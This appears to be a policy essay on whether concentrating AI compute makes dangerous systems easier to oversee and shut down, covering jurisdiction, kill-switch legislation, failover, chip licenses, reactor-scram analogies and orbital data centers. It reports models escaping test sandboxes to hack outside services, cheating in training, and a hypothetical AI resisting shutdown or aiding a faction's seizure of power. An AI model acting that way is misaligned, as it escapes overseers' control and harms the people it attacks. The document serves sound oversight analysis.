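Analysts can photograph Huawei's Horinger site from orbit and estimate how many chips it has, but that gives them no right to enter it or see what it is computing. Oversight also requires a government that can order inspections and punish a refusal. Congress could create that authority by law for the 72% of AI compute that is in the United States. Elsewhere, two or more governments may have a claim to authority over the same site.

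A country can normally regulate activity on its own territory. It can also claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, so jurisdiction over a data center can depend on its operator's nationality as well as its location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States.

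| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies tend to run the large, expensive projects, which are also the most relevant to frontier AI. About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. If American companies operate 48% of that, then about 81% of the world's AI compute, including what is in the United States, is subject to American law in some way. If they also operate every project whose operator is unknown, the figure rises to 87%.

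This estimate is rough because the study's data end in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the largest AI projects began. The study also uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and it probably misses many Chinese projects because China publishes little about them. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. In most other countries, at most one of the two powers could gain access through its own companies.

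A legal claim over a foreign site also gives a government less power than control would. Richardson and colleagues note that the government's real power depends on whether the company cooperates, what international agreements apply and what the government can enforce. American regulators could fine Microsoft for withholding records about a data center in Norway, but they would normally need Norway's consent to send inspectors there.

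The host government may have different goals for the site. Brookings, in a paper partly funded by Google's charitable arm, warns that host countries may be able to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A host could also use the site as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving an AI campus is slow and expensive. At Stargate UAE, American authorities could reach OpenAI through American law, but the Emirati government would control physical access. Brookings asks which kinds of work should go to which countries, and on what conditions. A company might, for instance, answer users' requests abroad but keep its unreleased models at home.

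Stronger legal powers also create dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that gathers AI chips in monitored places and tracks researchers, though they think an uncontrolled race would pose a greater risk of authoritarian rule. A list of sites that helps an honest regulator would also help a faction that wanted to seize the sites.

The draft agreement would give inspectors legal access in every member country, but a special inspection of an undeclared site would need a council's approval by consensus. The host would then have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil, although a veto would look like an admission of guilt. The draft also allows only 20 special inspections per country each year. That might be enough for a country whose chips were at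 a few dozen campuses, but it would cover very few of the sites in a country with thousands of small clusters.

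## Would a dangerous AI system be easier to stop if it ran at a few sites?

A right to enter an AI site is of little use in an emergency unless someone can also stop what is running there. A shutdown, meaning a deliberate, authorized stop of an AI system or training run, takes six steps. The number of sites matters much more for some steps than for others.

| Step | What it mostly depends on | Would fewer sites help? |
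|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | How closely the developer monitors its models | Hardly |
| Decide to stop | The evidence, and how much people rely on the system | Hardly |
| Have the legal power | Whose laws bind the operators | Only if fewer countries are involved |
| Reach every operator | How many companies run the system | Yes, if fewer companies are involved |
| Halt the work | Control software, with the power supply as a fallback | Yes, mainly for the fallback |
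| Keep it halted | Who else has the weights and enough chips | Yes, until the weights spread |

### Stopping a system and erasing it

Stopping an AI system means ending its computation, but erasing it is far harder because every copy of its weights must be destroyed. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also keep backups and earlier versions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company saw signs in February 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training, so engineers went back to a saved version and discarded three days of work. Saved versions let a company undo a mistake, but they also let whoever holds them restart a model after a shutdown.

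Even erasing every copy of a dangerous system's weights might delay its return by only a few months, because a developer that still had its data and code could train a similar model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, or about 100 days on 20,000 H100-equivalent chips.

Running a model takes much more hardware than storing it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 of them, or about 16 with room for working data. The table scales up this estimate, using 2025 prices and counting only the electricity the chips use.

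| Copies running | H100 chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11 kW | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 11 MW | $500 million |
| 90,000 | 1.4 million | 1,000 MW | $45 billion |

The setup in the first row needs about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, while the one in the last row would fill a site the size of Colossus 2. Closing the largest sites would therefore sharply reduce how much work a system could do at once, but it couldn't prevent someone from running a single copy.

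Whether shutting down a few sites would stop a dangerous AI system depends on the danger. A system that tried to outcompete human institutions would probably need a great many copies, while a single copy is enough if the danger is that the model can teach someone to build a weapon.

### Noticing the danger

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were in an outside organization's test environment, where a configuration error had given them internet access. For most such tests, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of the records, and only after the tests had run.

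Putting all of Anthropic's chips on one campus would not have exposed these incidents sooner, because the chips were doing ordinary inference and the harm happened on other people's computers. Better monitoring could have caught the harm, but people can ignore warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

Both companies have since sped up their monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes this pause as automatic,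 but OpenAI's own account leaves it to staff. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

In an hour, a 100 Gbps link could carry away 45 copies of a trillion-parameter model. A shutdown that takes an hour could therefore come too late even if it stopped every authorized copy, unless the data center had already blocked the transfer. Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It has also built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the attempt runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. These measures can work at any number of sites, though a company with many sites has more connections to check.

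### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident with several overlapping halts. It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was delayed longer and was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on August 18. Many jobs that used Astra, an upcoming model with possibly critical hacking abilities, were waiting for more secure machines. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did some Astra training. OpenAI reported no interruption to ChatGPT.

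The company presents the pause as its own decision but doesn't say who made it or where work stopped. It chose which jobs to stop by their risk, and other work continued, so the number of sites probably made little difference.

| Stop in 2026 | Who ordered it | What stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | The company | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month |
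| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Customers' access to two models | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI, July and August | The company | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | The company | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks and cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for most of the training |

Anthropic's August pause was also selective. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for human review or better monitoring software. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company stopped developing AI altogether.

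The pauses were easier than an emergency stop would be. Each company chose what to halt, had time to plan, and kept its paying customers. The companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that slowing down too much risks losing customers to a rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary.

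Neither company's account includes a timed test of an emergency stop across several sites. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior national security officials who had to advise the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. The exercise is useful practice for deciding how to respond, but it doesn't show whether a stop order would reach every machine or how long that would take.

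Deciding to stop a service that people rely on would be harder than deciding to delay training. Hospitals or utilities might have no substitute, and leaders who feared the consequences of a shutdown could wait too long. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the model was three days old and customers could still use the company's other models. Keeping an older, safer model ready would make it easier to withdraw a newer one, unless the same danger affected both.

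### Legal power to stop a system

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development and use around the world. The switch would have several levels, for different dangers and lengths of halt. A first version might work only inside the United States. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats their conclusion that only a path with such a switch, probably followed by a long halt, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

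One of Barnett and Scher's open questions was whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it. The US government partly answered this at 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

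The order shows that the government can already get a widely used American model withdrawn without a new AI law. But it covered access by foreigners, so it would have let Anthropic's American staff keep using the models, and it didn't require Anthropic to delete the weights. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

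The order may also have been a false alarm. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government let the model return after the company improved its safeguards. One of the weaker models was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and an American order to Anthropic could not have stopped that model.

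Several bills in Congress would create more specific powers. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which is law.

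| Proposal | Power over models | Would it cover systems already running? |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu's bill | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Apparently yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Suspend development or deployment | Apparently yes |
| Senate draft | Block unsafe models | Only if blocking includes recalling a released model |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | The approval rule covers new releases |
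| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Block dangerous models | Only if blocking includes recalling a released model |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes a power to suspend development, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. That power matters because a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. A law that only required approval before release would not have applied to that test.

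Concentrating AI chips makes a dangerous system easier to stop by legal means if it puts the chips under fewer governments. According to a rough estimate based on data center projects, about 81% of the world's AI compute is already subject to American law in some way. Moving the American part of that compute from 50 sites to five would give the US government no additional legal authority.

### Reaching every operator and halting the work

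Developers often run a model through several companies. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own services and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the government lifted its order, Anthropic promised to restore access on its own services the next day, but on the three outside clouds only "as quickly as possible". An emergency stop would also have to reach every company running the model. If each operator had an independent 99% chance of stopping within an hour, the chance that all of them did so would be 95% with five operators and 37% with 100.

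A company that manages all its machines through one control plane might stop work at 20 sites almost as quickly as at one. But the control plane may itself fail, as OpenAI's did in December 2024, and a hostile AI system with access to it could cause such a failure deliberately.

Cutting the power works as a fallback even if the control software fails. A crew would have to turn off the grid supply and any batteries and generators, so fewer sites would mean fewer crews to train. But at a shared site such as Colossus 2, turning off all the power would stop work for SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, even if only one of them had a dangerous system. If several gigawatt sites had to be shut down, grid operators would need to do it in stages to avoid a sudden loss of demand.

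Automatic failover can undo a site-by-site shutdown, because software designed to survive accidents may treat a closed site as a failure and restart that site's work elsewhere. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo can continue training with only one working group of chips, so closing seven of eight sites might only slow a run down. Operators need to cancel the job everywhere before they turn off the machines, and check that nothing restarts it.

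*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a company that trains a model across its own sites and a network of volunteers with no central coordinator. The company can cancel its training job. In a fully decentralized network, nobody would have the authority to stop all the computers, and if some were lost, the rest could reorganize themselves and accept replacements. No training network was fully decentralized when the paper was written, but several startups were working toward it.

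### Keeping the system halted

If only one company has the weights, a shutdown can last as long as the company, or a government supervising it, prevents anyone from restarting the model, which requires guarding the backups as well as the chips. Inspectors could watch the largest sites for forbidden work, as Scher and colleagues propose, but someone who stole a copy of the weights could run the model on a few racks elsewhere. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights.

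A government could order websites to remove a model that anyone can download, but existing copies would remain on private computers in many countries. Kryś and colleagues argue that shutdown still has some value, because running such a model at scale requires expensive chips that are mostly in large clusters. A government could order cloud companies to stop running the model, which might shut down most of the copies in use. By the earlier estimate, running a thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model outside the cloud would require about $500 million worth of chips.

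Concentrated compute offers less protection against small models and dangers that require only one copy. This protection will also weaken as chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to run capable models on less hardware. Concentration can therefore limit the use of a downloadable model for a time, but it can't reverse the model's release.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic losses of control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. An AI system that still runs only at a few known sites probably belongs in the first group, because people would know which sites to close, though closing them might cost billions of dollars and disrupt essential services. For the second group, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in advance in ways to limit what a rogue AI could attack.

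Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread around the world look unreliable. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three for RAND: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a global shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI programs to hunt down the rogue one. The explosions might destroy power grids but spare chips in well-shielded buildings, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and society depends on it. The hunting programs don't exist yet and could get out of control.

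Vermeer examined three measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and worldwide. He left out cutting power to data centers because it is more local, though he thinks local measures would probably be critical to an overall response. For a system that hasn't spread beyond a few sites, cutting power would be much better than any of the three. This benefit of concentration is temporary, and a single undetected copy of the weights could end it.

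### Who controls the sites and the switch?

The features that make AI easy to stop also make it easier to seize. The five largest sites have about 4.85 million H100e, enough to run roughly 300,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. A faction that captured these sites and their model weights would gain a large AI workforce, provided it could keep the power on and find people to run the machines.

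Barnett and Scher cite research by Davidson and colleagues on how a small group could use AI to take power. The central argument in that literature is that past coups needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to take part, and that AI systems could do enough of their work to weaken that check. Concentrating compute at a few sites adds to the danger because a faction would have to persuade or coerce fewer people. But the faction's opponents would also need to cut fewer power lines to shut the AI systems down, if they could still reach the lines.

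Spreading chips among many sites wouldn't help much if the same few companies still controlled them. A president who could give orders to five company heads might gain control of hundreds of sites without sending troops to any of them. Dividing control among independent owners would do more to prevent this, but it would also make an emergency stop harder to coordinate.

A switch that can only turn systems off is less dangerous than control of the sites, but its holder could still abuse it. A government could shut down one company's models on a pretext and leave a favored rival's running. The June order affected only Anthropic, took effect at once and came without a detailed explanation. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and the order ended within three weeks. A government with worse motives could use a similar order against a company that had refused to help it. Anthropic supports a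 power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Barnett and Scher worry that people without authority might take over an off switch, or that a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other systems. They think a treaty with the same rules for every country would carry the least risk of authoritarian control. Even so, they rate their preferred plan as a medium risk for locking in bad government, and a low risk for war, misuse and loss of control.

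Requiring more than one person to approve a stop can reduce abuse, but it can also block a necessary stop. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of approving a wrongful stop and a 5% chance of failing to approve a necessary one, and that they decide independently. Requiring two officials to approve would lower the chance of a wrongful stop from 5% to 0.25% but raise the chance of missing a necessary one from 5% to 9.75%.

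| Who must approve | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of missing a necessary stop |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Both of two | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree reduces both errors, but only if the officials are independent. Three people whom the same president can dismiss might all give in to the same pressure. A judge or a foreign government would be a better check, but would probably take longer to act.

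A law could let one official order a short stop that would end after a few days unless a court extended it. Stopping a model does not delete its weights, so its owner could restart it if the court found no good reason for the order. A wrongful stop could still seriously harm people who relied on the model, so even a short stop would be safer if they had another system to use.

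## Can compute survive accidents and still be stopped on command?

An AI service survives an accident if any site with enough capacity keeps running, but a complete shutdown needs every site to stop. Extra sites therefore help with accidents and get in the way of a shutdown. Suppose a company runs a system at *N* sites. Each site has a probability *p* of going down in an accident and a probability *q* of ignoring a stop order. If the sites are independent of one another, then

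chance of losing every site = p^N

chance that every site stops = (1 − q)^N

The table sets both *p* and *q* at 5% purely for illustration, because no AI company has published how often its sites fail to stop when ordered to.

| Number of sites | All sites lost | All sites stop | At least 90% of the compute stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 60% | 91% |
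| 20 | negligible | 36% | 92% |
| 100 | negligible | 0.6% | 99% |

The last column applies if a dangerous system needs more than a tenth of the compute to do serious harm. A shutdown of twenty equal sites then succeeds even if two keep running, which raises the chance of success from 36% to 92%. The chance doesn't change with five sites, because each has a fifth of the compute. Nine sites would be the worst choice, at 63%, because each would have slightly more than a tenth, so the shutdown would fail if even one kept running.

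Large numbers of sites do well in that column only because the 5% failure rate is below the 10% tolerance. If 15% of sites ignored the order, the chance of success would be 40% with twenty sites and 10% with a hundred. The tolerance also doesn't help if a single copy of the model is dangerous, because 16 H100 chips can run a trillion-parameter model.

A second way of stopping each site helps in every case. If crews cut the power wherever the software order fails, and they also fail 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, each site keeps running 0.25% of the time. All twenty sites then stop 95% of the time, as often as one site with one method.

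### One command for every site

Companies rarely have to send each site a separate order to stop, because the software that assigns work to every site can also withdraw it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several data centers, and Kryś and colleagues classify the training run as having many locations but one coordinator.

Suppose this shared channel fails 2% of the time, and a site that receives an order fails to stop only 0.1% of the time. Twenty sites would all stop 96% of the time, and five sites 97.5%, so the number of sites hardly matters. But in 2% of cases every site would keep running, which would almost never happen if the orders failed independently.

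The stop-order channel also creates a way to lose every site at once. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an engineer's mistake or an intruder sends a false stop order, a five-site company's chance of losing all its sites rises from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000. Shared software faults, like those in cloud outages, have the same effect.

An attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 illustrates both dangers. As Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers got into the network that managed customers' modems and used it to send commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, and many needed replacing. The outage also cut a German manufacturer's contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept running although nobody could command them remotely.

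A dead man's switch deals with the turbine problem by making the machine stop when it loses contact. Ansari describes a proposed chip with thousands of small security blocks, each of which would disable part of the chip unless it regularly received a cryptographic license. Another proposal would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its license expired. At Colossus 2, that would still leave the computing capacity of 14,750 H100s.

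The length of the license determines which risk the company takes. With one-hour licenses, a fault like Amazon's 14.5-hour outage in Virginia could stop every chip that depended on the licensing service. With one-week licenses, the chips would keep running through the outage, but if the direct stop order failed, a dangerous system could run for up to a week. A company could use short licenses for chips that run unreleased models and longer ones for chips that serve hospitals.

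Chip off-switches are not available yet. Ansari rates them as needing research and development, and new chips that include them would then take years to replace old ones. Some designs would blow tiny fuses in the chip if they detected tampering, so a false alarm could permanently destroy a working chip.

Peer-to-peer training networks are meant to have no shared channel. Startups working on decentralized training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. Cutting the links between computers wouldn't stop such a network promptly. INTELLECT-1 was an early model trained over the internet, and its computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, working alone in between. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also tolerates lost connections, but Google can still cancel the job.

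### How emergency stops have performed

Operators stop (or "scram") a nuclear reactor in an emergency by driving control rods into its core. Reliability studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1990s estimated that a reactor's shutdown system would fail about once in every 100,000 times it was needed. If twenty AI sites each had a shutdown system that reliable, all twenty would stop on command 99.98% of the time.

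Scrams have failed, though, because of shared weaknesses. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in June 1980, 76 of 185 control rods didn't go all the way in during a routine shutdown. Each rod had its own drive, but the drives on one side of the core emptied their water into the same pipework, which was already partly full. Operators needed several attempts and about 15 minutes to insert every rod.

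At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, an automatic shutdown signal failed to open either of two redundant circuit breakers because the same part in each had been poorly maintained. An operator pressed the manual button about 25 seconds later, and the reactor shut down because the button also triggered a different part of the breakers. The automatic system had failed in the same way three days earlier, but operators had pressed the button so quickly that nobody noticed. A drill can hide this kind of fault unless someone checks which mechanism stopped the machine.

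Stopping a system can also do damage. At Chernobyl in 1986, the control rods had graphite tips that briefly increased the reaction as they went in, which contributed to the explosion. The nearest equivalent for a group of AI sites is a sudden drop in demand on the power grid when they shut down. Otherwise, a data center is much easier to make safe than a reactor. Chips stop producing heat once they lose power, while the reactors at Fukushima shut down correctly in 2011 but kept producing heat, and melted because nobody could cool them.

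Standards for factory machinery require an emergency stop to override every other function. They also require that releasing the stop button not be enough to restart the machine. Failover software that restarts a closed site's work elsewhere would break both rules.

The American trading firm Knight Capital had no plan for responding to a software failure in August 2012, when one of its eight servers missed an update and began sending unintended orders to the stock market. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then began sending unintended orders too. The firm took 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million.

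These cases are a good guide to failures caused by broken parts and confused staff, but a poor guide to resistance from the system being shut down. Unlike a reactor, an AI system with access to its operator's control software might try to keep running, so real shutdowns would probably fail at least as often as they do in drills.

### Designs that serve both aims

The next table applies the same illustrative numbers to several designs. The shared channel fails 2% of the time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a false stop order.

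| Design | All sites lost or stopped by mistake | All sites stop when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 95% |
| Five sites, separate orders | 3 in 10 million | 77% |
| Five sites, two independent ways to stop each | 3 in 10 million | 98.8% |
| Twenty sites, separate orders | negligible | 36% |
| Twenty sites, shared channel | 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| Twenty sites, shared channel and local crews | 1 in 1,000 | 98.6% |

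Five sites, each with two ways to stop it, do well on both survival and shutdown. Twenty sites can nearly match them on shutdown, but only with a shared stop channel, which brings back some of the risk of losing every site at once. A false stop order, unlike a fire or a missile, usually leaves the machines intact, and engineers can restart them within hours, so the 1 in 1,000 risk is less alarming than it looks.

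The case for more sites is mainly financial. To cover the loss of any one site, each of five equal sites needs 25% more capacity, while each of twenty needs only 5% more. Five to ten sites seems a reasonable compromise, provided they don't share a power supply. None of the five largest AI sites is on the separate grid that serves the western United States, so moving a planned site from Ohio to Arizona would do more to help compute survive an accident than building a second one in Ohio.

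**Concentrated training, dispersed inference.** A company could train its models at one or two closely monitored sites and answer users' requests from many others. Pausing a training run wouldn't interrupt service, and losing an inference site would cause only a minor disruption. The training site wouldn't have to be enormous, since most of the 2026 Claude models needed only a small part of a large campus.

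Whether work runs at a monitored site should depend on the model, though, not on whether the work is training or inference. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, which is inference, so tests and internal use of unreleased models belong at the monitored sites too. The design also makes outages harder to manage. A company's cheapest backup capacity is its research chips, but those are at monitored sites, and connecting one to the public in a hurry would create new ways for unreleased weights to leave.

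Ansari describes proposals that would require several parties to cryptographically sign a large training run before it could start, much like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. If all five parties must sign and each is unreachable 1% of the time, the run is delayed 4.9% of the time. If any three of the five signatures are enough, the run is delayed about 0.001% of the time, but blocking it takes three refusals instead of one.

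The right rule depends on whether stopping wrongly or failing to stop would do more harm. Delaying a new training run costs money and little else, so a single refusal could reasonably be enough to hold it up. A service that keeps ambulances moving should stop only if several parties agree. Nobody has built a prototype of either arrangement for AI chips, and Ansari lists an unresponsive signatory as one of the unsolved problems. Many governments would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Proposals to share that power among countries exist only in outline.

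Regular drills have greatly improved failover, the transfer of work away from a failed site. Netflix runs its service in several Amazon cloud regions and practices moving all of its users out of one of them. In 2018 it cut the time this takes from about 50 minutes to less than ten. An AI company could test both failover and shutdown in one exercise. Staff would close a site and check that its work moved elsewhere, then cancel the job everywhere and check that nothing restarted it.

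Shutting down each site for an hour a month would reduce a company's capacity by 0.14%. With twenty sites, that is 240 tests a year. If all of them succeeded, the company could be 95% confident that a site fails to stop less than 1.25% of the time, which implies at least a 78% chance of stopping all twenty. A year of drills would be enough to show whether the 5% failure rate in these tables is too pessimistic, though it would take years to show that sites stop as reliably as a reactor scram.

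### Data centers in orbit

Computing satellites would be an extreme form of dispersal, with thousands of separate units and no staff at any of them. SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), for approval of up to a million satellites. The FCC conditionally approved the application on November 25, 2026. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

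The company hopes to launch the first of these satellites, called Starmind, in 2027. Each would have about 120 kW for computing (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, that would power about 140 H100e, so matching Colossus 2 would take roughly 10,400 satellites.

Google is moving more slowly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that the company launched a test satellite on October 1 for a year of experiments. According to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026), a larger launch with the rocket company Blue Origin should follow in early 2029, and each satellite in that launch would have about as much computing capacity as one data center rack.

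It is uncertain whether any of this will grow beyond a pilot. In *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, Canales (2026) argues that it won't soon, because SpaceX's goals require thousands of launches a year and regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for its Starship rocket. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the license, but the launch numbers are a serious obstacle. In *Escape velocity*, the AI policy writer Leicht estimates that putting a gigawatt of computing in orbit would take 250 launches. At that rate, matching Colossus 2 would take all 145 yearly launches for more than two years.

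Cost is the other obstacle. In four independent models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs from about 50% more than on the ground to over three times as much. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) is more optimistic about the long run, estimating that the two would cost about the same if launch prices fell from roughly $1,500 per kilogram to $100. But it expects no meaningful share of compute to be in orbit before 2030 unless AI itself speeds things up. Early satellites would probably run inference, because the links between them are too slow for most training.

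A saboteur can't walk up to a satellite, and a storm or regional blackout on Earth can't disable one. Leicht argues that space still favors the attacker because satellites can't hide or shelter in a bunker, but this advantage is much smaller against a whole constellation than against a single satellite. Destroying half of an orbital version of Colossus 2 would require hitting 5,200 satellites, and the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites.

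Interfering with the satellites' communications would be far cheaper than shooting them down. States can already jam, hack and dazzle satellites, according to the Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit and geopolitics will follow*. Such an attack would kill nobody directly, which might make it tempting. But according to another Lowy Institute commentary, the victim could take it for part of a wider campaign against its space infrastructure.

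Orbital AI systems can't easily be inspected, sanctioned or shut down, according to JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026). The point about sanctions is overstated, because a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and the American government can still fine or sue SpaceX.

The satellites would be easy to count too, because they would be 70 to 75 meters across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*) and ground telescopes and radar can track much smaller objects. But nobody could attach a sensor or examine a chip after launch, so inspectors would have to do both beforehand, at the factory SpaceX plans in Bastrop, Texas, or at the launch site. Two or three locations would be much easier to cover than thousands of data centers, but any mistake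 would stay in orbit for years.

No crew can cut the power to a satellite in orbit, so shutting one down depends entirely on the command channel. If each satellite failed to shut down only once in 10,000 stop orders, all 10,400 would shut down just 35% of the time. On average, one would keep running, with enough chips for about eight copies of a trillion-parameter model.

Starmind satellites would normally communicate by laser and use radio only for backup and emergency commands. Under the license, SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference on those radio frequencies, and it must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference itself. Those terms are ordinary for a backup link, but they would be a problem if radio were the only remaining way to stop a dangerous system.

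Leicht wants governments to require a remote kill switch, and perhaps a dead man's switch as well, before large numbers of these satellites go up. A dead man's switch would stop a constellation that had cut itself off from the ground, but it would also let anyone who could jam the signal until the licenses expired turn off the whole fleet.

Grounding the rockets would reduce orbital computing capacity only slowly. Forethought assumes that 9% of this capacity fails each year and nobody can repair it, so a constellation that received no replacements would still have about 62% of its capacity after five years.
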